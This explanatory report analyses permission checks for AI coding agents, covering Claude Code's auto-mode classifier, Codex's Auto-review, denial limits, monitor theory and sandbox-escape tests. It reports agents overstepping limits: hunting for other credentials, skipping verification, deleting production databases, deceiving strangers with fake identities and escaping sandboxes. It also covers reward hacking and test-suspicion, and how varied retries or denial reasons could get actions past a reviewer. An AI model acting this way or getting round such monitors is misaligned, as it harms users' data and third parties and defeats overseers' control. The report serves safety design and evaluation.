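Checkpoints during the task are a compromise. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed them where their model predicted the least total time, including interruptions and repeated work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured speed and preference, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints catch more dangerous actions.

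#### Showing consequences

An approval prompt could show what an action will do instead of the command itself. A person can judge "delete 3,000 customer records, no backup" more easily than a line of database code. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software in which a tool can preview its changes before making them. The preview comes from the tool, so the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's own description, which may be wrong.

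In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display. With so few participants, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected, but the extra confidence suggests that a clearer display can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

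Interrupting people helps them somewhat to notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. With a single notice at the start, participants spotted something odd 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped their work raised it to 25%. The alert helped most where checking was easy. Detection rose from 6% to 40% in a task about cover letters, but only from 9% to 15% in one about managing email. Technical experts did no better than other users.

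These comparisons are rough because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so in real use the software would have to recognise the problem first. Software that can do that reliably could block the action instead of raising an alert that people miss three times out of four.

#### Practice alarms

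An employer could also plant harmless test prompts in ordinary work, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and tell reviewers when they miss one. Reviewers would then see "dangerous" requests more often and get the feedback they normally lack, and the employer could measure how reliable their approval is. If reviewers came to suspect that every alarming prompt was a test, they would still refuse it, which is the right response to a real one.

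The evidence so far is thin. In the groups that saw reminders or alerts, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack told Li and colleagues they would be more cautious in future, but people often say this after a fright. A useful trial would plant a second command a month later and compare the people who had practised with those who hadn't.

### When nobody answers

None of these remedies helps if the engineer is asleep. The rule for silence then makes a large difference to the overnight deletion:

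| If no reply comes | The deletion requested at 2 a.m. | The other chores |
|---|---|---|
| Deny after ten minutes | Doesn't run | Continue |
| Wait, with the whole run suspended | Runs after approval at 8 a.m. | Wait until 8 a.m. |
| Wait, with only the deletion suspended | Runs after approval at 8 a.m. | Continue if they don't depend on it |
| Proceed after ten minutes | Runs at 2:10 a.m. | Continue |

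If an agent proceeds when an approval request times out, an unattended run is equivalent to bypass mode with a ten-minute delay. Suppose the reviewer is away for half of all harmful requests and refuses 13.6% of the rest. Then 93% of the harmful requests go through if silence counts as approval, compared with 43% if it counts as refusal. When silence counts as approval, an agent following an attacker's planted instructions could also get its requests through by making them when the reviewer is away, such as at night.

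An agent can reasonably proceed without an answer when the action is easy to undo and the person has agreed in advance that silence means yes, as when an email program holds each message for a minute so the sender can cancel it. The delay gives the person a chance to object, but the designer shouldn't count that as a review.

Denying on timeout is safer, though it also blocks every harmless request that arrives overnight. The software should report the request to the agent as expired, not refused, because nobody has decided whether to allow the action. It should also keep the request for the engineer to see in the morning.

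If the software waits for a reply, a person can still approve the action. Pan and Hou's system saves the exact request and suspends it while the agent works on other tasks. When a person approves, the action resumes with the same details, so the agent can't alter what the person agreed to. However, they describe no deadline for the reply, and circumstances can change while the request is suspended. By eight o'clock, someone may have put real customer records in the table. Faramesh's second evaluation after approval helps, but for a deletion the software should also produce a fresh preview when the engineer opens the request.

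When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent can normally try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if there is no way to ask. Ending the run seems right when an agent is blocked repeatedly, but excessive when one question about test data goes unanswered.

For most overnight runs, the software should probably suspend only the action that needs approval, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and treat the request as refused if the engineer hasn't answered by a set time. It can also leave fewer questions unanswered by reviewing the list of chores at six in the evening, before the engineer leaves, and asking for the permissions it expects to need.

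## Refusing one action and letting the agent carry on

When no one is there to answer an agent's permission request, the software can also refuse that one action and let the run continue. Computer scientists studied this option long before AI agents existed, as part of a theory of what one program can prevent by watching another program's actions.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

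Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take. If the step would break the policy, the monitor's only possible response is to stop the program. One of the paper's example policies forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, any attempt to send a message ends the program.

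Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, meaning policies under which some bad thing never happens. If *P*(*σ*) means that the run *σ* obeys the policy, then for a safety property

¬*P*(*σ*) ⇒ ¬*P*(*στ*)

for every continuation *τ*. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing the program does afterwards can repair it.

The rule "release every lock you take" is not a safety property. An agent that holds a lock may still release it, so the monitor can never detect a step at which the agent has broken the rule. If the monitor stops the agent for some other reason while it holds the lock, the stop itself breaks the rule. A monitor also can't enforce a time limit such as "nobody waits more than 50 seconds", because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock.

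Schneider also considered having the monitor notify the program of a violation so that it could try a different step. A monitor that can choose between notifying and stopping the program can enforce the same policies as one that can only stop it, but a monitor that must always notify can enforce fewer. In his model, refusing single actions therefore adds no protection, and a monitor that refuses them should still be able to halt the run.

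### Dropping and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more powers and worked out what each one gains. One of their examples has three actions. A program acquires a shared resource, uses it up to twice, and releases it. The owner then finds that the resource can't handle the load and tightens the policy to one use. The program attempts "acquire, use, use, release":

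| Monitor | What it can do | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop the program | acquire, use |
| Suppression | Stop it, or drop single actions | acquire, use, release |
| Insertion | Stop it, or add actions | acquire, use, release (the monitor adds the release, then stops the program) |
| Edit | All of these | acquire, use, release |

The truncation monitor halts the program at the second use, which leaves the resource locked. The suppression monitor drops the second use and lets the program release the resource itself. If the policy required at least one use and the program attempted "acquire, release", only a monitor that can insert actions could add the missing use. Software that makes a backup before each deletion similarly inserts an action.

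Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by whether it is sound, meaning everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning it leaves permitted runs unchanged. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, an earlier version of the work, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker point out that a monitor can be sound by stopping every program immediately. A permission check is unsound if it allows a forbidden action, and not transparent if it blocks a permitted one.

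The suppression monitor succeeds in the example because every possible run ends with a release. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if a program can attempt any actions in any order, and a monitor must pass each permitted action through before considering the next, then all four monitors can enforce exactly the same policies, the safety properties. This is because a run that violates the policy at one point might still satisfy it later, so a monitor that edits the run too early may alter one that would have been permitted.

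The result changes if the monitor may replace a run with an equivalent one. Suppose users must log in with a password, and a login without one has no effect if a proper login follows. A suppression monitor can drop the login without a password and wait for a proper one. A truncation monitor must either let it through, which breaks the policy if no proper login follows, or end the run, even if the user was about to comply.

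A language model can produce almost any tool call at any time, so an agent resembles an unconstrained program. Refusing an action instead of halting the agent is therefore useful mainly because the agent can complete more work afterwards, and it rarely adds protection.

### An agent can read the refusal

In this theory, the program's next action doesn't depend on what the monitor did to the last one. An agent, however, receives an error message and chooses again. Bauer and colleagues expected ordinary programs to need such a signal to recover from a dropped action, and warned that some couldn't continue without it, for instance if the action was meant to fetch input.

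*Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's calls against a verified plan, refuses some calls and halts the run in other cases. In one run, the agent tried to skip a required check. The software blocked the call and returned a list of the available actions, and the agent corrected itself. But if a tool has already run and its result violates an assumption in the plan, the software aborts the run. This division is sensible because refusing a call before it runs leaves everything as it was, whereas after a broken assumption the plan's guarantee no longer covers the remaining steps.

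Refusing an action can also leave a task half-finished. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that blocking unsafe actions one by one doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task safely. In the customer-table example, an agent that is allowed to copy records but not delete the originals could continue through all ten batches and leave every customer in both tables.

But a refusal can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark whose tools accept actions that break the written policy, and found that blocking those actions could raise the share of tasks completed. Without the block, a forbidden change silently corrupted the data and the agent couldn't recover.

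All of these monitors also need a policy that software can evaluate exactly, which rules out instructions like "Don't delete anything the user would want to keep." *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adapts the theory by fixing a tolerated rate of missed blocks and looking for the best monitor at that rate. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI address the same problem by using a second language model to judge whether an action is acceptable.

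### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier that caught far more planted commands than 1,053 testers did. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs started from the command line still begin in Manual mode unless someone chooses auto mode.

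Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gave this order in September 2026:

1. The software applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, except for the broadest allow rules.
2. Reads, and edits to files in the working folder, run without review. Protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
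4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and tries an alternative.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the classifier's hard and soft rules. A hard rule, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, applies whatever the user says. A soft rule doesn't apply if the user asked for that exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. An instruction to delete stale test data might therefore not authorise deleting 3,000 rows from a table called "cust_tmp_2".

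The classifier also enforces limits that the user sets in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". But the software shortens long conversations to save space, and if it removes that message, the limit no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

#### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file could contain instructions from an attacker. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

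Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When the user's messages were removed, the classifier missed the fewest actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

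The missing context makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In the overnight run, the classifier would see the delete command with the second token but nothing about the file the token came from, so it would have to notice that the engineer never mentioned such a token. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode should block includes a similar case, in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials.

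#### Two stages

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the software rarely has to run the slower second stage.

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
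|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed blocks, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed blocks, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

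The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures because the actions came from real sessions, but nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The classifier has since moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so its current rates may differ.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. With *q*, *c* and *d* as before, it pays for itself when

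0.081(1 − *q*)*c* > 0.104*qd*.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage is worthwhile only if *d* is less than about 780 times *c*. If a false block wastes ten seconds on a retry, the average harmful action must do less damage than about two hours of lost work. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the limit is about nine days. Anthropic's tests don't show how common harmful actions are, so we can't tell from them whether the second stage is worthwhile. A company whose agents can reach a production database might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage for commands to that database.

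### Why one false block shouldn't end the run

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long run gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. If it reviews 500 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If every block halted the run, false blocks would end half of all runs by action 173, and only about one run in seven would finish. If the software instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue, a run would have two false blocks on average. Anthropic says each one usually leads to a single retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another way.

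These figures are for 500 reviewed actions. A run in which most actions are file reads would reach that number much later.

The classifier's errors aren't fully independent. If they were, three false blocks in a row would happen in about one in every 30,000 runs of 500 actions. But if the classifier's settings don't list a storage bucket as the company's, it may block every upload to that bucket. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks this kind of information. The user can fix this by describing the company's systems in the settings.

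In a customer story, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But by the arithmetic above, a session with only 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

### Codex's Auto-review

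OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox, and the agent has to request approval only for actions outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how a second agent handles those requests in place of the user:

1. The main agent submits the exact action it wants to run.
2. The reviewer receives the request with a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results.
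3. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. It can first look up missing facts, using read-only commands, but seldom does.
4. After a denial, the software tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by other means. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative, or else must stop and ask the user.

This last instruction is only a stated boundary, but the sandbox remains enforced throughout.

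The illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published breaks down as follows:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

At these rates, a 500-action run would produce about 36 prompts under manual approval. With Auto-review, about one in seven of these runs would stop for the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were correct, or whether any of the 713 approvals was a mistake.

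OpenAI measured missed blocks with synthetic tests because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. In April 2026, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, which are attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed the extra cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

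The reviewer also scored 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench. A run counts as a success if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is easier than catching each harmful action. An earlier harmful action may already have been executed by the time the reviewer rejects one.

Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of overeager actions, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 90.3% for Codex's reviewer. OpenAI wrote its test cases, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions, where the user's wishes are often less clear.

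The two reviewers also receive different evidence. Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it can check where "job abc123" came from, but those results can also carry an attacker's text. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive them, which avoids that exposure but means it can't check where the job came from. Codex's reviewer also gives the agent a reason for each denial, whereas Claude Code usually returns the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A specific reason should help an uncompromised agent find an acceptable alternative sooner, though it could also help a hijacked agent find a way past the reviewer.

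### Repeated denials

Both companies limit how often an agent can run into the reviewer:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Longer count | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| When the agent reaches a limit | The software goes back to asking the user | The software ends the turn |

A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. In both systems, a single approval resets the count of consecutive denials.

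The limits exist because each new attempt is another chance for the reviewer to miss a harmful action, as with retries against a fail-open check. If a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and attempts are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. With 20 attempts, the chance is 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer that has blocked a command once will probably block it again. But an agent that varies the command each time comes closer to these figures.

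Codex's longer count covers only the last 50 reviews, while Claude Code's never expires. If Codex's reviewer denies every sixth request, the agent could collect 100 denials over 600 reviews without reaching the limit of ten in 50. Claude Code would intervene at the twentieth denial. However, its count will also eventually interrupt a well-behaved agent. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent reaches 20 denials after about 5,000 reviewed actions. With the first stage alone, it would reach 20 after about 235, which is one practical argument for the second stage.

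#### When no user is present

In an unattended run, Claude Code can't go back to asking the user. Anthropic's March 2026 post said that Claude Code ends such a run when it reaches either limit. According to the September 2026 documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and the agent keeps working. Anthropic seems to have changed the behaviour between the two dates, and neither page gives a reason.

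The newer rule suits a run whose later tasks are unrelated to the blocked action. If the classifier wrongly refuses three uploads in a row, the agent can still run the tests and write its report. But the limit no longer restrains a hijacked agent, which can keep trying for the rest of the run. The change also removes a warning, since a company whose scripts treated an early exit as a sign of trouble would now see the run finish normally.

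A designer could keep most of the safety of failing closed and most of the continuity of failing open by withdrawing the agent's riskier tools when it reaches a permission boundary. The agent could still read files and finish harmless tasks, and the software could alert someone.

### When the reviewer gives no verdict

A model that reviews actions can crash, time out or return nonsense. When this happens, both systems fail closed for that action and let the run continue in most cases.

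*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, confirms that Codex refuses the action if its reviewer times out or returns a malformed answer. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and sends the agent a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The agent can then reasonably retry the action, which it shouldn't do after a denial.

Claude Code distinguishes several failures. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Error reference* described three:

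- If the classifier's model is overloaded, the agent receives a message to wait briefly and retry.
- If the classifier's answer is unreadable, the software blocks the action.
- If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, the software asks the user. In an unattended run it aborts, because the conversation will only get longer and a retry can't succeed.

Reads, searches and edits in the working folder continue in all three cases, since they don't need the classifier. An agent can therefore do useful work during an outage, which makes failing closed less disruptive.

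Claude Code lists blocked actions under "Recently denied", where the user can approve a retry. In September 2026, this list left out actions refused because the classifier's answer was unreadable or because a separate safety system had rejected the classifier's own request. An engineer who checks only that list wouldn't learn that those actions never ran.

Codex also lets users override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account and can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow an override.

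### Later tests

Anthropic has since published more figures to support making auto mode the default. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

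Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, with 720 attempts per model:

| | With the reviewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Most of the difference between the products comes from the models, since the attacks almost never worked on Claude even without the classifier. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well auto mode blocks injections. It gives more evidence about Auto-review, which stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

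Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a harmful action that was as serious as deleting production data and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is the only comparison based on harm in ordinary use, but it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than under manual approval, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

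### What the developers don't promise

Both companies say their reviewers reduce risk but don't eliminate it. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the user's systems.

Trębacz and colleagues report that, during testing, OpenAI found cases in which someone could mislead Auto-review into approving a command. The company is working on these cases but doesn't expect this kind of reviewer ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Unlike a deny rule, which blocks a matching command every time, a language model may approve a command it refused earlier.

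They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check anything. For example, an agent with permission to edit a project's code could add a security flaw without making a request.

When its own employees use Codex, OpenAI backs up the reviewer with settings they can't override. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these settings keep Codex inside a sandbox, block listed websites, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. If the reviewer wrongly approves an upload to a blocked site, the network settings still block the connection.

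## What agents do after a refusal

Refusing one action and letting the run continue is safe only if the agent accepts the refusal. If the software blocks a deletion and the agent finds another way to delete the same records, the block has only briefly delayed the deletion.

### Why a refusal can look like an obstacle

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, an agent that stops at a permission error scores zero, while one that gets around the error and finishes scores full marks.

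Trębacz and colleagues describe this pressure in Codex. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, so the agent may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. This is partly why OpenAI gives the approval decision to a separate agent, which has no task of its own to finish.

Suppose finishing a task earns one point, and stopping to report a refusal earns *h*. A workaround finishes the task with probability *s*, and the grader notices it with probability *k* and deducts *L* points. Training then favours the workaround when

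*s* − *kL* > *h*.

Consider a workaround that succeeds 80% of the time and earns one point when it does. If the grader catches one workaround in ten and stopping earns nothing, the penalty for being caught has to exceed eight points before stopping scores higher on average. If an honest report earns half a point, a penalty of just over three points is enough. But an agent that earns points for reporting refusals may learn to give up on tasks it could have finished legitimately.

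Users also want agents to be persistent. If a download server is down, a good agent tries another. But the agent may get a similar error message whether the server has crashed or somebody has decided that the agent shouldn't have the file.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers intended. The experiment showed one way that flawed training incentives can lead to broader misbehaviour, and the resulting model still looked largely normal on broad safety tests. Anthropic said it had not confirmed that reward hacking caused any real incident.

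### Four reasons to cross a boundary

Anthropic separates four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. All four could apply to the overnight run, in which the database has rejected the agent's credential and another token sits in a nearby file:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent uses the token because the engineer asked for the deletion and the token would get it done. It understands the goal but goes further than the engineer would approve.
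- **Honest mistake.** The agent takes the token for one that opens only the test database, when it also opens the production database.
- **Outside manipulation.** An attacker has planted an instruction to use the token in something the agent read.
- **A goal of its own.** The agent uses the token for a purpose that neither the engineer nor an attacker gave it.

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it didn't see the last of these in practice, though it tests every new model for it. It tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. Overeagerness is hard to spot because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

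Blocking the action is the right response in every case, but what the agent does next depends on why it tried the action. An agent that has confused two databases can correct itself if the refusal names the right one. An overeager agent may look for another way to finish its task unless the refusal makes clear that the result itself is forbidden. A hijacked agent may keep following the attacker's instructions for as long as it can read them, and an agent with its own goal could use the refusal to learn what to disguise. Refusing the action and letting the agent continue therefore suits honest mistakes best. The software usually can't identify the cause, which is a good reason to limit repeated denials.

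### Three cases from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published several examples from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. It began searching configuration files and environment settings for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic wants Claude Code's auto mode to block this because those tokens may have been issued for a different job.

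In another case, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips verification. The agent treated the failed check as a fault in the command rather than a refusal.

In the third case, Anthropic explains, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Nobody had refused the agent anything, but it had reached a boundary on who could read the report. A safeguard that watched only for behaviour after refusals would have missed the attempt.

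Clearer error messages would help with the first two cases. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent also receives an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer path, not a way around the block. A database that rejects a password sends no such instruction. A designer could have the surrounding software add one to every authentication error, along with the name of someone who can grant access.

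Agents often respond well to a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, but does not report how often they occur. Companies can most easily describe the attempts their checks caught, so their examples may not be typical of the attempts that got through.

### Incidents outside the companies' own checks

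In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his production database. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, which was wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases. That separation would be an enforced boundary, whereas Lemkin's freeze relied on the agent to follow instructions.

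The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026 behaved much like the one in Anthropic's log that searched for other tokens, but nothing stopped it. If the token the agent found had granted only the permissions needed for its original purpose, the workaround would probably have failed.

Both stories rely largely on the customers' accounts. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are better documented. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release products. In nine runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

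*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, and that Anthropic judged this to be severe overreach and dishonesty. The actions seem to have served the assigned challenge, which would make them closer to overeagerness than to a goal of the model's own. However, "overeager" understates how serious it is to deceive strangers to finish a test. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

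Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that began with false information. In an evaluation partner's set-up, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents look at least partly like honest mistakes, since an agent that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back.

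Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows that a count can easily be too low. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the agent had internet access, and one of them contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

### How often agents cross a boundary

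Anthropic's Siren test measures this under controlled conditions. It gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Siren as having 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some task descriptions add urgency or suggest searching for what the agent needs, but none authorises it to leave the sandbox. A stronger outer sandbox keeps the test away from real systems. The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's finished products.

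Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. Help Net Security's figures for the use of outside credentials or files, reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, appear to match the middle measure:

| Model | Reached outside, or tried to | Used outside files or credentials | Used them without justification |
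|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21–32% | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The ranges are for the newest models as a group, and *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same ranges. These models still reach outside the boundary in at least a fifth of scenarios, but they use what they find in only about one in 30. That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it is less reassuring where the boundary protects secrets, because an agent that opens a confidential file has already broken confidentiality, even if it never uses the contents.

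Anthropic hasn't established why the newer models do better. Its researchers think training examples and practice environments with clear limits may have helped, which would fit the argument about grading.

The newer models may also behave better because they suspect a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose the model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios and never uses outside resources in those. Its rate in the remaining scenarios is then

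3.1% / (1 − *a*).

If the model suspects that half of the scenarios are tests, the rate is about 6%. If it suspects nine in ten, the rate is 31%, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5. This calculation is pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, but it shows that the rate depends heavily on how often the model suspects a test, which is hard to measure.

Siren also overstates the risk in one respect, because few real sandboxes have both a gap and something useful beyond it. Monitoring gives much lower rates. In the system card (safety report) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that one class of incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these incidents, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. But a long run contains many responses, and at a rate of 0.01%, a run of 500 would have about a 5% chance of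 at least one such incident. The figure also excludes any incidents that the monitoring missed.

Siren's agents encountered a gap in a sandbox, not an explicit refusal, so its rates don't directly measure what agents do after a refusal. The effect of clear instructions in the same test gives some idea of how they might respond to one.

### Stated and enforced boundaries

In Siren, Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its limits to the system prompt, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission. According to 杨, this reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A few sentences of instruction are therefore worth writing, even though the software doesn't enforce them.

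Instructions don't replace enforcement. An agent that reaches outside in 2% of temptations has about an even chance of doing so at least once in 35 independent temptations. A hijacked agent may also ignore the instructions. When Anthropic combined them with auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, a result of 0% is still consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 0.2%.

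The reporting tool is a sensible addition because it gives an agent that finds a gap a useful option besides giving up or carrying on.

An enforced boundary stops an agent whatever its reason for trying to cross. Claude Code's deny rules apply in every permission mode, including bypass mode, and asking the agent in conversation to change modes has no effect. But a rule against one delete command can leave other ways to remove the same records. Limiting the credential's permissions is safer, because the database then rejects the deletion however the agent attempts it.

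Enforcement can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

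Well-built sandboxes have a better record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but they didn't compromise any outside system. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to define explicit limits, use hardened sandboxes with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.

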